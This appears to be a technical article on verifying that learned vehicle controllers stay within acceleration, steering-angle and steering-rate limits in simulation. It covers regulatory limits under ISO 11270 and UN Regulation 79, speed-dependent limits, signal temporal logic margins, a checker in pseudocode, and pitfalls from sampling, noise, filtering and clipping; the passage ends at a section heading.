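# Checking acceleration and steering limits of learned controllers in simulation

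## Learned controllers and the limits on acceleration and steering

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from rules written by an engineer. In a car it is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in measurements such as the car's position in the lane, heading and speed, and outputs an acceleration and a steering angle many times a second. Both outputs have limits, as does the rate at which the steering angle may change. A common way to show that a learned controller stays within these limits is to simulate many drives and inspect the records. How strong this evidence is depends on where the limits come from and whether anything inside the controller enforces them.

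### How a controller learns, and what becomes of its limits

In imitation learning the network copies a teacher. For vehicles the teacher is often a model predictive controller (MPC). At every step, an MPC predicts the vehicle's path over a short horizon, solves a small optimisation problem to find the best sequence of commands that satisfies its constraints, and applies the first command. This can be slow. Costa Vianna, Goubault and Putot (2021), in *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control for an Autonomous Vehicle*, measured 6.75 milliseconds per command for their MPC and about 6 microseconds for a small network that copied it. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives computing time as the typical reason for replacing a teacher that already performs well enough.

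The teacher's limits are part of the optimisation problem it solves. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a steering MPC for a small indoor vehicle whose steering limit is ±28°. The bounds on the steering angle and on its change from step to step are hard, so the optimiser cannot return a command outside them. The network is not given these bounds. It is trained on situations paired with the teacher's commands, usually by minimising a loss equal to the squared difference between the teacher's command and its own. If the teacher commands exactly 28°, network outputs of 27° and 29° incur the same loss, although 29° breaks the limit.

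The network's architecture does not enforce the limits either. In this design, the last layer is a weighted sum with no cap. The inner layers use the tanh function, which stays between −1 and 1, so the output has a maximum, but it depends on the weights and is unrelated to the 28° steering limit. Vu and colleagues also trained with a more informative loss, which fixes the network's command as the first move in the teacher's optimization problem and measures the resulting objective over the rest of the horizon. That loss is defined only for commands that already satisfy the bounds.

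Errors also compound. A slightly wrong command puts the car in a slightly different place, where the next command is also a little off, until the car reaches situations that the teacher never visited and the training data do not cover. The standard remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), is to let the network drive, record what the teacher would have commanded in the states the network reached, and train again on the enlarged data. Vu and colleagues found that this reduced tracking error on the physical vehicle for all three kinds of network they tried. Even so, how closely a network matched its teacher was a poor guide to how well it drove. The network with the smallest average steering error, 1.82°, strayed further from the path (0.047 m, root mean square) than one with a steering error of 2.31° (0.039 m). Another network steered more abruptly than its teacher, changing the steering angle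 by 7.67° per step compared with the teacher's 6.41°.

*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) states that a network trained to copy a model predictive controller (MPC) loses the MPC's explicit guarantees, and that there is usually no longer a way to enforce them. Measured violations vary. The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) covers a network that ran 2,800 times faster than the MPC it copied. Its average constraint violation was low, but ten times the MPC's. By contrast, the network in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) kept the tool's hammer within its 0.012 m position limit over 40 consecutive simulated impact cycles, while a conventional speed controller broke the limit repeatedly. A network can therefore keep the limits of the MPC it copied, but these 40 cycles are evidence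 only about similar conditions, because nothing in the network guarantees the same result in others.

A stronger argument needs a bound on the error. If the network's command never differs from the teacher's by more than ε, and the teacher stays at least ε inside the limit, then the network stays inside the limit too. This is why *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* says the worst-case error must be verified; a small average error is not enough. Karg and Lucia used a practical version of this idea in 2019, which *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* reviews. They tightened the teacher's constraint before training a network to copy the teacher, and in simulations of a small plant the network respected the original constraint.

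The steering angle alone is easy to limit. Passing the network's final output through tanh and multiplying by the limit keeps every command within the range, whatever the weights are. Costa Vianna and colleagues did this, and Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, suggest it for any control limit that amounts to a fixed range. This method does not limit the steering rate, which depends on two successive commands. A tanh layer does not link one command to the next, so the output can jump from full left to full right in a single step.

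Reinforcement learning does not use a teacher. The network drives in simulation and receives a numerical reward after each step, and training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. Costa Vianna and colleagues trained a second controller for the same car in this way. Their reward was minus the squared distance to the next reference point. It had no term for steering effort or steering rate, so nothing in the training discouraged abrupt steering. The controller tracked well, staying within 1 cm of the MPC's path.

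Some designers add a penalty to the reward for breaking a limit, but the controller with the highest reward may still break it. If exceeding the steering rate limit for one step adds a penalty of 1 and reduces the penalty for tracking error by 2, that controller exceeds the limit. A larger penalty makes violations rarer. However, training averages the reward over the sampled situations, so a violation that occurs once in a hundred thousand steps hardly changes the average, and a situation that never occurs in training has no effect on it.

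A third option is to leave the network's output uncapped and enforce the limits downstream. Plessen (2018), in *Encoding Motion Primitives for Autonomous Vehicles using Virtual Velocity Constraints*, tried capping the output of a network whose commands could leave their intended range, found that this did not speed up learning, and relied on the simulated actuators to impose the angle and rate limits. This design is reasonable, but it makes the controller's commands and the car's actual behavior separate signals, so anyone checking limits needs to know which one was recorded.

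### The closed loop and the bicycle model

The *command* is the acceleration or steering value that the controller outputs, before anything alters it. The *achieved value* is the acceleration or steering that the real or simulated vehicle then produces. The *control period* is the time between two successive commands. It is 20 milliseconds in the vehicle of Vu and colleagues and 0.1 s in the running example below.

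The controller and the vehicle form a *closed loop*. At step k the vehicle is in a state x(k), which might consist of its position, heading and speed. The controller π computes a command u(k) = π(x(k)), and the vehicle moves to a new state x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)). Each command therefore changes the input to the next one. A test that feeds the controller a list of recorded situations misses this effect, because the situations that matter are those that the controller's own commands lead to.

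For the vehicle f, the simplest model in common use merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. This is the kinematic bicycle model. With position (x, y), heading φ, speed v, front wheel angle δ and wheelbase L (the distance between the axles), Plessen writes it as

- rate of change of x = v cos φ
- rate of change of y = v sin φ
- rate of change of φ = (v/L) tan δ

A body that moves at speed v while its direction turns at some rate accelerates sideways at v times that rate. Multiplying the third line by v gives the lateral acceleration:

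a_lat = v² tan(δ) / L

The speed enters squared. Doubling the speed at the same steering angle quadruples the sideways acceleration.

Lateral jerk is the rate of change of lateral acceleration, and passengers feel it as a lurch. At constant speed, differentiating the formula for lateral acceleration gives (v²/L) times the steering rate, divided by cos² δ, which is practically 1 at motorway steering angles. Braking or accelerating in a bend adds a further term, (2v/L) tan δ times the longitudinal acceleration. This term is small on a motorway, about 0.7 m/s³ for a car that brakes at 3 m/s² from 25 m/s while cornering at 3 m/s².

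The model assumes that the tyres roll where they point and never slide, which holds in gentle driving but not in violent manoeuvres. Simulators also differ in what the controller commands. In CommonRoad's *Kinematic Bicycle Model*, the controller commands the steering *rate*, and the steering angle is part of the vehicle's state. In highway-env, a lightweight simulator popular for reinforcement learning, the controller commands the angle directly, so one has to compute the steering rate by dividing the difference between two successive angles by the time between them.

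### What the car can do, what is safe, and what a rule permits

Limits on acceleration and steering can be physical, safety-related or regulatory. The physical limits include the steering rack's end stop, the top speed of its motor, and the maximum force that the engine, brakes and tyres can produce. A real car cannot exceed these limits, whatever the controller commands. The limits that keep the people inside safe are usually far lower, and they change with speed, grip and lane width. Regulatory limits are figures that a committee agreed on for one class of system.

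Simulator documentation mostly lists physical limits, or default values used in their place. Examples are CommonRoad's *BMW 3*, a parameter set for motion-planning research; *Vehicle Dynamics*, which documents the simulator of TIER IV, a Japanese maker of self-driving software; and highway-env's *Actions*.

| Simulator | Longitudinal acceleration | Steering angle | Steering rate |
|---|---|---|---|
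| CommonRoad | 11.5 m/s² | 1.066 rad | 0.4 rad/s |
| TIER IV | 7.0 m/s² | 1.0 rad | 5.0 rad/s |
| highway-env | ±5 m/s² | ±0.785 rad | none listed |

The steering rate limits differ by a factor of more than twelve, and highway-env lists none, so a command there can swing the wheels through 90° in one step. The same network could pass in one simulator and fail in another. By default, highway-env also clips commands that fall outside the range, so the achieved value is within the range even when the command was not. TIER IV has a default dead time of 0.24 s between a steering command and the start of the response, more than two control periods in the running example.

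Staying within these limits doesn't guarantee a comfortable or even survivable drive. CommonRoad, for example, allows an acceleration of 11.5 m/s² both lengthways and sideways, which is more than the acceleration of gravity.

Rules for driver assistance are much tighter. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), the international standard ISO 11270, covers lane keeping assistance, which helps a driver stay in lane on motorways and similar roads. It requires that the lateral acceleration induced by the system not exceed 3 m/s², and recommends that the lateral jerk, averaged over half a second, not exceed 5 m/s³. (The standard's catalogue page misprints the unit of the jerk limit as m/s², which is a unit of acceleration.) The standard also limits the braking caused by a lane keeping action to 3 m/s². If the braking exceeds 1 m/s², it may reduce the car's speed by no more than 5 m/s. The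 stated purpose of all these limits is to let the driver use the system safely in all situations. ISO has marked the standard for revision.

UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment is the binding rule in many countries. Under Revision 4 of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), the manufacturer of a lane keeping system declares a maximum lateral acceleration, which may be at most 3 m/s² for cars and light vans and 2.5 m/s² for buses and heavier trucks. In use, the system may exceed its declared value by up to 0.3 m/s², but it may never exceed the 3 or 2.5 m/s² limit. Between 60 and 100 km/h, a car's declared value must be at least 0.5 m/s², because a system that steers too weakly would not keep the car in its lane. An assisted lane change may add no more than 1 m/s² to the lateral acceleration caused by the curve of the road.

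Paragraph 5.6.2.1.3 of the regulation limits the "moving average over half a second of the lateral jerk" to 5 m/s³. Average jerk over a window is the total change in acceleration divided by the window's length, so the lateral acceleration may not change by more than 2.5 m/s² between any moment and the moment half a second later. A brief spike in jerk above 5 m/s³ can therefore comply with the limit. Read literally, the rule also permits a twitch of the wheel that reverses itself within the half second, because the opposite changes in acceleration cancel.

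These limits are still being negotiated. In February 2020 AVERE, the European association for electric mobility, proposed a limit of 4 m/s² for cars travelling at up to 60 km/h, falling linearly to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h. These values would apply only above 4 °C and without heavy rain. The document is on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. A later proposal would have let a system exceed 3 m/s² by up to 40 per cent for two seconds when a bend tightened unexpectedly. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), France, the United Kingdom and the European Commission supported it, the Netherlands objected that it could lead drivers to rely on the system too much, and the proposal was eventually withdrawn.

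GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) records that the UN's vehicle forum adopted a further series of amendments after Revision 4, in March 2026, mainly so that authorities can approve vehicles with automated driving systems, including those without manual controls. Checks run for approval should use the limits from the series that applies to the vehicle. Anyone who applies 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³ to a self-driving car should say that both figures are borrowed from systems with a driver in charge. Revision 4 does not cover several kinds of steering that are more autonomous.

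### Why the limits must depend on speed

The running example is a car with a wheelbase L of 2.7 m, a steering angle limit of 0.5 rad (about 29°), a steering rate limit of 0.4 rad/s and a control period of 0.1 s. The steering angle can therefore change by at most 0.04 rad per control period. These are ordinary values, and the steering rate limit matches that of CommonRoad's BMW model.

At 25 m/s (90 km/h), v²/L is about 231 m/s². At that speed, a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² corresponds to a steering angle of 0.013 rad, or three quarters of a degree, and a lateral jerk of 5 m/s³ corresponds to a steering rate of 0.022 rad/s. Steering at the permitted 0.4 rad/s would produce a lateral jerk of about 93 m/s³.

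| Speed | Angle that gives 3 m/s² | Steering rate that gives 5 m/s³ | Jerk when steering at 0.4 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.31 rad | 0.54 rad/s | 4 m/s³ |
| 10 m/s | 0.081 rad | 0.14 rad/s | 15 m/s³ |
| 15 m/s | 0.036 rad | 0.060 rad/s | 33 m/s³ |
| 20 m/s | 0.020 rad | 0.034 rad/s | 59 m/s³ |
| 25 m/s | 0.013 rad | 0.022 rad/s | 93 m/s³ |
| 30 m/s | 0.009 rad | 0.015 rad/s | 133 m/s³ |

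(The jerk columns assume constant speed and wheels that point nearly straight ahead.)

A fixed limit on steering rate can still allow too much jerk, even when jerk is averaged over half a second. Suppose the car is driving straight at 25 m/s and the controller steers at full rate for a single control period, then holds the wheel still. The steering angle reaches 0.04 rad and the lateral acceleration reaches 9.3 m/s², three times what the rules allow. Averaged over half a second, the jerk is 18.5 m/s³, nearly four times the limit. A check against only the steering limits of 0.4 rad/s and 0.5 rad would pass this run.

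In Plessen's experiments, some simulated manoeuvres began at 120 km/h with the wheels already turned by 20°, well inside the angle limit of the running example. The trained controller recovered with the actuator limits in force throughout, but in the worst case the car first went 62.1 m off to the side.

So the check has to compute its limits from the speed at each step. In the running example, the steering angle may not exceed 0.5 rad or arctan(3L/v²), whichever is smaller. The steering rate may not exceed 0.4 rad/s or, under a strict limit on momentary jerk, roughly 5L/v², again whichever is smaller. The end stop of the steering is the tighter limit on the angle only below about 4 m/s, and above that the lateral acceleration limit is tighter. The fixed limit on the rate is tighter than the jerk limit only below about 6 m/s.

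The same arithmetic shows roughly how accurate a learned controller must be. The lowest average steering error that Vu and colleagues' network reached in copying its teacher was 1.82°, which is harmless on a model vehicle moving at 0.15 m/s. In the running example, at 25 m/s, the same error would cause more than 7 m/s² of unwanted lateral acceleration. A steering error in degrees should therefore be reported together with the vehicle's speed.

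### Checking after the fact

An after-the-fact check works on finished simulations. Each simulated drive, from a start state to an end, is a *run*. The checker uses the recorded signals, with some care over sampling and filtering, to compute the steering angle, steering rate, accelerations and jerk at every step. It then compares these values with the limits for the speed at that step. The result for each limit is a *margin*, the distance between the signal and the limit at the worst moment of the run, which is negative if the signal crossed the limit. The check does not change the controller or block any of its commands, and it covers only the runs that someone chose to simulate.

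These limits also don't account for other traffic. A controller that holds its speed and drives straight into a stationary lorry stays well within every limit in this section. Low limits can even prevent a car from stopping in time, since braking at 3 m/s² from 25 m/s takes 104 m. For this reason, the United Nations' Regulation 79 prescribes not only acceleration limits but also a minimum gap to a vehicle approaching from behind in the target lane. If the approaching driver starts to brake at 3 m/s² after 0.4 s, the gap must never shrink below the distance the lane-changing car covers in one second. For a car at 25 m/s with another approaching at 35 m/s, the formula gives a minimum initial gap of about 46 m. If the first car pulls out with a gap of 15 m, the second car will hit it even when braking as the formula assumes, although the first car's lateral acceleration can stay below 1 m/s²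 throughout.

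## Checking one recorded run

Each step in checking a run is easy, but a small mistake in any of them can cause a run that violates a limit to pass.

### The procedure

The log should include the time, the vehicle's state including its speed, the network's command and the achieved value at every control period. The loop that calls the network should log the command before any clipping, smoothing or rate limiting, because the simulator's own log may hold only the altered value. Achieved values should be logged more often, ideally at every internal step of the simulator, because the wheels keep moving between commands.

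The check should cover both the commanded and the achieved values, because the commands show whether the controller respects the limits and the achieved values show whether the car does. The result for the car holds only for cars with the same actuators.

If the simulator keeps the steering rate as part of the state, log it directly. Otherwise compute it from successive angles by finite differences:

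r(k) = (δ(k) − δ(k−1)) / Δt

The usual array functions for differences return one value fewer than they receive, because the first sample in the log has no predecessor. The jump from the initial wheel angle to the first command therefore goes unchecked. This can easily be the largest jump of the run, since a randomly chosen start state is unrelated to the network's first command. Logging the wheel angle before the first command and using it as the missing predecessor closes this gap.

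This formula is called the backward difference. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which scores driving paths partly by their jerk, instead uses central differences, which combine the samples on either side of the current one. Their error shrinks with the square of the time step for a smooth signal, but commands are not smooth, so the backward difference is the better choice for them. If the steering command alternates between 0 and 0.06 rad every 0.1 s, the central difference is zero at every sample, while the backward difference is ±0.6 rad/s.

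The check should then compare each signal with its limit at the speed recorded in the same sample, and report the smallest margin with its time, the signal and the state of the car. A bare "pass" does not distinguish a run that stayed at half the limit from one that almost reached it. The state is needed to restart the simulation just before the worst moment and find out what happened.

### The limits as one formula

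Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on signals that change over time. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) explains that STL adds numerical comparisons to an older logic of timed events, and that each formula can be evaluated either as true or false or as a number, usually called robustness, that measures how strongly the signal satisfies or violates the formula. For the acceleration and steering limits here, robustness is the margin.

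The three limits of the running example fit into one formula:

φ = G[0,T] ( |a| ≤ 3 and |δ| ≤ δmax(v) and |r| ≤ rmax(v) )

G means "always", here from the start of the run to its end at time T. The acceleration limit of 3 m/s² comes from the lane keeping standard, and δmax and rmax are the speed-dependent limits on steering angle and steering rate.

The rules for the number are short. In the version that *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives, the value of a comparison is the distance between the signal and the threshold, the value of "and" is the smallest value among its parts, and the value of "always" is the smallest value over time. Applied to φ, they give

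margin = min over t of min( 3 − |a|, δmax(v) − |δ|, rmax(v) − |r| )

A positive margin implies that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative margin implies that it violates it. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states this as a theorem. A margin of zero counts as a pass here, because a signal that may not *exceed* a limit may still equal it. Margins from different papers can have opposite signs, because some papers subtract in the opposite order. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving*, for example, subtracts the limit from the peak jerk, so a positive value means that the jerk exceeded the limit.

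The formula takes the minimum of margins in different units, so it can give the wrong signal as the worst. At 25 m/s the steering angle limit is 0.013 rad, so the angle margin can never exceed 0.013 and will nearly always be smaller than an acceleration margin in m/s². If a car brakes at 2.9 m/s² with its wheels almost straight, the steering angle would still count as the worst signal. Dividing each margin by its limit fixes this. The margin of each signal becomes 1 − |signal|/limit, and a value of 0.2 means that the signal reached 80 per cent of its limit.

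### A checker, and six samples

The whole check fits in a few lines:

```
prev  = wheel angle before the first command
worst = infinity
for each sample (t, v, a, angle):
    rate        = (angle - prev) / dt
    angle_limit = min(0.5, arctan(3 * 2.7 / v^2))
    rate_limit  = min(0.4, 5 * 2.7 / v^2)
    m_acc   = 1 - |a|     / 3
    m_angle = 1 - |angle| / angle_limit
    m_rate  = 1 - |rate|  / rate_limit
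    m = min(m_acc, m_angle, m_rate)
    if m < worst:
        worst = m
        where = (t, signal with the smallest margin, state)
    prev = angle
result = "pass" if worst >= 0, otherwise "fail"
report result, worst, where
```

(At a standstill v² is zero, and the checker should use the fixed limits of 0.5 rad and 0.4 rad/s.)

Here is an invented run of six samples, 0.1 s apart. The wheels point straight ahead before the first command, and the car is accelerating as it enters a bend.

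| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Angle (rad) | Rate (rad/s) | Acceleration margin | Angle margin | Rate margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.75 | **−0.48** |
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 0.030 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 0.041 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 0.050 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 0.056 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
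| 0.5 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 0.058 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.83 |

The run fails, with a worst margin of −0.48 at time zero, when the steering rate was 0.20 rad/s and the limit at 10 m/s was 0.135 rad/s. A checker that skipped the first difference would report a pass with a margin of 0.15. A checker that computed the first difference but used only the fixed rate limit of 0.4 rad/s would also report a pass, with a worst margin of 0.18 from the steering angle at the end of the run.

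Whether the run passes also depends on whether the jerk limit applies to momentary or averaged jerk. The rate limit in the code comes from a strict limit on momentary jerk. UN Regulation 79 limits lateral jerk averaged over any half second to 5 m/s³. If the wheels follow the commands at once, this average peaks at about 4.8 m/s³ in this run, so the run would satisfy the regulation's limit. Anyone reporting the result has to say which limit the check used.

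This code can miss two faults in the record. An empty log leaves the worst margin at infinity, which counts as a pass. A missing value stored as "not a number" makes the comparison in `if m < worst` false in most programming languages, so the code can skip a corrupt sample without reporting an error. The checker should reject a log that is empty, has gaps in its time stamps or contains missing values.

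### What happens between samples

Suppose the car is moving at 5 m/s, where the steering rate limit is 0.4 rad/s, and the steering command changes by 0.03 rad from one 0.1 s control period to the next. The computed rate is 0.03/0.1 = 0.3 rad/s, so the command passes. But this is an average over the period, and the wheels may exceed the limit for part of it.

A simple model of a steering actuator is a first-order lag, in which the wheels turn at a rate proportional to the gap between the commanded and actual angles. With a time constant of 0.05 s, the rate is the gap divided by 0.05 s. Right after the jump the gap is 0.03 rad, so the wheels start turning at 0.6 rad/s, 50% above the 0.4 rad/s limit. The rate then decays and falls below the limit after about 20 ms.

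Logging the achieved angle does not help unless the log is fine enough. This is the rate that the checker would compute from the first two logged angles after the jump:

| Time between samples | Computed rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.26 rad/s | pass |
| 0.05 s | 0.38 rad/s | pass |
| 0.01 s | 0.54 rad/s | fail |
| 0.001 s | 0.59 rad/s | fail |

If only the commands are available, the actuator model gives a stricter limit on the change between commands than the 0.04 rad found by multiplying the rate limit by the control period. Right after a new command, the gap between the commanded and actual wheel angles is the size of the step plus the 13.5 per cent of the previous gap that remains with this lag and control period. The wheels therefore stay within 0.4 rad/s if they start at the angle of the previous command and no command differs from the one before by more than about 0.017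 rad.

*Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013) notes that a robustness value computed from samples only approximates that of the continuous signal, and that the known error bounds require sampling dense enough for the formula. For a single signal with a fixed limit, if the signal changes by at most K per second, then between two samples h seconds apart it can rise at most K·h/2 above the higher one. For a steering angle that changes by at most 0.4 rad/s, this is 0.02 rad at 10 samples per second and 0.002 rad at 100. At 25 m/s the angle limit is only 0.013 rad, so at 10 samples per second this bound cannot show that the angle stays within its limit between samples.

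The steering rate has no such bound in the lag model, because it jumps the instant a new command arrives. The checker should take the rate from the simulator immediately after each command, or compute the peak from the model as above. (The simulator's own integration step adds an error of its own, which finer logging cannot remove.)

### Noise, and the filters that remove it

Finer sampling, however, increases the effect of measurement error on the computed rate. Suppose each recorded angle has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.001 rad, or about 0.06°. The error in the difference between two such angles has a standard deviation √2 times as large. At 100 samples per second, the checker divides the difference by 0.01 s, so the error in the computed rate has a standard deviation of 0.14 rad/s.

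If the wheels are still and the errors are normally distributed, a minute of such data contains about 28 apparent violations of the 0.4 rad/s limit. At 25 m/s, where the limit is 0.022 rad/s, nearly nine in ten samples appear to exceed it. Sampling at 1,000 per second would make the error in the calculated steering rate ten times larger.

A simulator's internal values don't have this noise, which is another reason to log the steering rate directly. The noise appears when the log holds the output of simulated sensors, or when the same checker runs on data from a test car. Rounding causes similar errors. If the log stores angles to three decimals, the smallest non-zero rate that can be computed from them at 100 samples per second is 0.1 rad/s. Real instruments also have limited resolution. A test protocol from the European New Car Assessment Programme, Euro NCAP (2011), recommends a resolution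 of 0.25° for the steering wheel angle. In a car whose steering wheel turns 15 times as far as the road wheels, a single step of that size at 100 samples per second appears as a road wheel rate of 0.029 rad/s, which exceeds the limit at 25 m/s.

The usual remedy is to filter the computed rate. Averaging it over ten samples (0.1 s) cuts the noise from 0.14 to 0.014 rad/s, but it also reduces the real 0.6 rad/s spike from the lagging actuator to 0.26 rad/s, so the run passes.

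*A phase-aware AI car-following model for electric vehicles with adaptive cruise control* (2025), which compares jerk in electric and combustion-engine cars, shows how much filtering matters on real data. For the combustion-engine cars, the raw jerk ranged from −4 to 4 m/s³ and the filtered jerk from −0.8 to 0.8 m/s³. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* uses a comfort limit of 0.9 m/s³. By that limit, the same drives fail before filtering and pass after it. Some of the raw peaks are surely noise, but we can't work out how many from the two ranges alone.

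It is good practice to show both the raw and the smoothed signal. *Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors* (2021) smoothed measured acceleration with a moving average before computing jerk, and plotted the raw acceleration in grey behind the smoothed curve. The jerk stayed below 0.1 m/s³ except for some peaks of up to 0.25 m/s³, which came from the actuators. The true peaks were probably higher, because smoothing lowers short peaks, but the measured ones are far below the 1.5 m/s³ that the paper cites as comfortable.

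Commands should never be filtered before a check, because a command is an exact number produced by a program. It has no measurement noise, so any spike in it is real. A filter for achieved values is worth testing first, by adding a violation of the shortest duration that matters to a clean record and seeing whether the checker still finds it after filtering.

### Clipped commands

Many simulators clip commands to a permitted range before applying them, as highway-env does by default. If the log contains the clipped commands and the check uses the same limits, the margin is never negative, so the check passes whatever the network outputs.

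Clipping can also hide steering rate violations. If a network's steering command alternates between 0.6 and 0.9 rad, changing at 3 rad/s, and the simulator clips it at 0.5 rad, the log shows a constant 0.5 rad and a rate of zero.

When the limit in the check is tighter than the clip, as the speed-dependent angle limit is at most speeds, a clipped log can still produce a failure. However, it understates the size of the violation, because commands of 0.9 rad and 0.5 rad are recorded as the same value. Long stretches in which a signal sits exactly on a round number suggest clipping, as does a worst margin of exactly zero in many runs. The surest test is to replace the network with a line of code that always commands 1 rad and confirm that the check of the command fails, which takes a minute.

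Clipping a car's commands may well make it safer. But a run with clipping tests the controller and the clip together, so the report should give the share of steps at which the clip changed the command.

### How UN Regulation 79 handles measurement

Regulators ran into the same problems with real cars. Revision 4 of the UN regulation (UNECE, 2019) describes track tests for lane keeping systems. In one test, the car drives hands-free at constant speed round a bend that requires 80 to 90 per cent of the declared maximum lateral acceleration. The testers record lateral acceleration and jerk. The car must not cross a lane marking, and the half-second average of the jerk must not exceed 5 m/s³. Another test uses a bend and a speed that would require more than the declared maximum plus 0.3 m/s², and the recorded acceleration must still stay within the regulation's limits.

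Without the half-second average, noise would make the jerk impossible to measure. If the acceleration signal has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s², differences between successive samples at 100 per second give a jerk error of about 7 m/s³, which is more than the limit. Averaging over half a second reduces the error to 0.14 m/s³.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments*, a 2020 supplement added measurement rules, including a sampling rate of at least 100 Hz (samples per second) for dynamic tests and specified filters with a cut-off frequency for determining lateral acceleration. A filter suppresses signals above roughly its cut-off frequency, so a lower cut-off removes more noise but also more real spikes. Testers must also state where in the car they measured the acceleration and where its centre of gravity is. Sensor position matters because, at 25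 m/s and a lateral jerk of 5 m/s³, a sensor one metre ahead of the centre of gravity reads 0.2 m/s² too high. A body roll of 3° can add another 0.5 m/s² from gravity.

Agreeing on this took about two years. Germany and South Korea presented the first proposal in February 2018, and the working group asked for a more detailed justification of the sampling rate and the filter. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany proposed that September that the filter and the tolerances be considered together, and the group was concerned, among other things, about how filtering affects the interpretation of results. Germany's proposal makes sense because a filter lowers the measured peak and a tolerance raises the permitted one, so a car that benefits from both may be well over the limit even if each is reasonable alone. In September 2019, the trade associations of carmakers and their suppliers proposed changes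 to the draft tolerances, including the one for lateral acceleration. The final vote was 36 in favor and none against.

A simulation meant to predict the result of such a track test should use the test's sampling rate, filter and measuring position, with the filter and its cut-off taken from the text of the supplement. These rules apply to measured lateral acceleration and do not justify filtering a network's commands. The 100 Hz sampling rate is a minimum for test equipment, and changes can still occur within the 10 milliseconds between samples.

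### Setting and disclosing tolerances

The tester can use the margin to set a tolerance. *Signal Convolution Logic* (2018) states, for a related notation, that with a margin of r, errors of up to r in the compared quantities cannot change the verdict. This applies to margins in physical units, before dividing by the limit. So if the tester can bound the total error by e, a margin above e is a pass and a margin below −e is a failure. The report should list anything in between as undecided.

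*Beyond the Proving Ground* (2026) reports 27 tests of assisted lane changes on public roads, using a single type-approved car model and a laser scanner. Each test compared the gap to the approaching vehicle with the minimum in Regulation 79. In six tests, the car completed the lane change although the measured gap was too small. After allowing for errors in distance and timing, three of the six remained violations at 99 per cent confidence, and the other three were inconclusive.

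In the running example at 25 m/s, the angle limit is 0.013 rad. An error budget might allow up to 0.002 rad for movement between samples at 100 Hz and 0.0005 rad for the shift in the limit caused by a speed error of 0.5 m/s. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 rad needs an allowance of about 0.005 rad, which the noise will almost never exceed in a minute of samples. These allowances total 0.0075 rad, so only angles up to 0.0055 rad clearly pass. That angle is equivalent to a lateral acceleration of 1.3 m/s², compared with the permitted 3 m/s². With exact values from the simulator, only the allowance for movement between samples remains, and angles up to 0.011 rad pass. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that this method of subtracting error allowances is valid for STL formulas in general, provided that each comparison responds to errors in the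 signals at a bounded rate.

This tolerance makes the check stricter, whereas many tolerances used in practice forgive small violations. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes a check that flags a vehicle only after it violates an acceleration limit three times within 60 seconds, for at least one second each time. A vehicle with two ten-second violations would pass. Such a rule may suit a comparison of driving styles, but passing it does not show that the car stayed within its limits.

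If a check must tolerate some violations, that tolerance should be written in the formula, where a reader can see it. *Signal Convolution Logic*, for instance, has formulas that limit the share of a time window in which a condition may hold, such as 30 per cent of three seconds. The tolerance should also be worded unambiguously. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* describes a proposal to amend the rules for crash data recorders because authorities could interpret an accuracy tolerance in different ways. The new text specifies ±10 per cent of the accelerometer's full range. For a sensor that reads up to 20 m/s², that is 2 m/s², whereas 10 per cent of a 3 m/s² reading is only 0.3 m/s².

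The tester should set the tolerance before looking at any results, and publish it with the error budget used to set it, the sampling rate, the filter and the worst margin at zero tolerance. Readers can use that margin to apply a different tolerance.

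## Choosing the simulated runs and searching for violations

The checker can find a violation only if it occurs in one of the simulated runs, so the result depends heavily on which runs the tester chose.

### Scenario parameters

A scenario describes a drive that a simulator can execute. Its parameters are the things that may change between runs, such as the car's initial speed, its starting offset from the lane centre, the curvature of the road, tyre friction, and the positions and movements of other vehicles. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats the operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which a system should work) as the set of all combinations of parameter values, so each scenario is one point in that set.

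A parameter matters only if the simulator models its effect. Friction changes nothing in the kinematic bicycle model, whose tyres never slide. With a tyre model, a friction coefficient of 0.3 caps the car's total acceleration at about 2.9 m/s², so a command for 3 m/s² in a bend makes the car slide.

Another vehicle's movement changes over time, so testers usually describe it by its values at a few moments, called control points, and interpolate between them. Each control point adds a parameter.

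### Replays, random samples, grids and pairs

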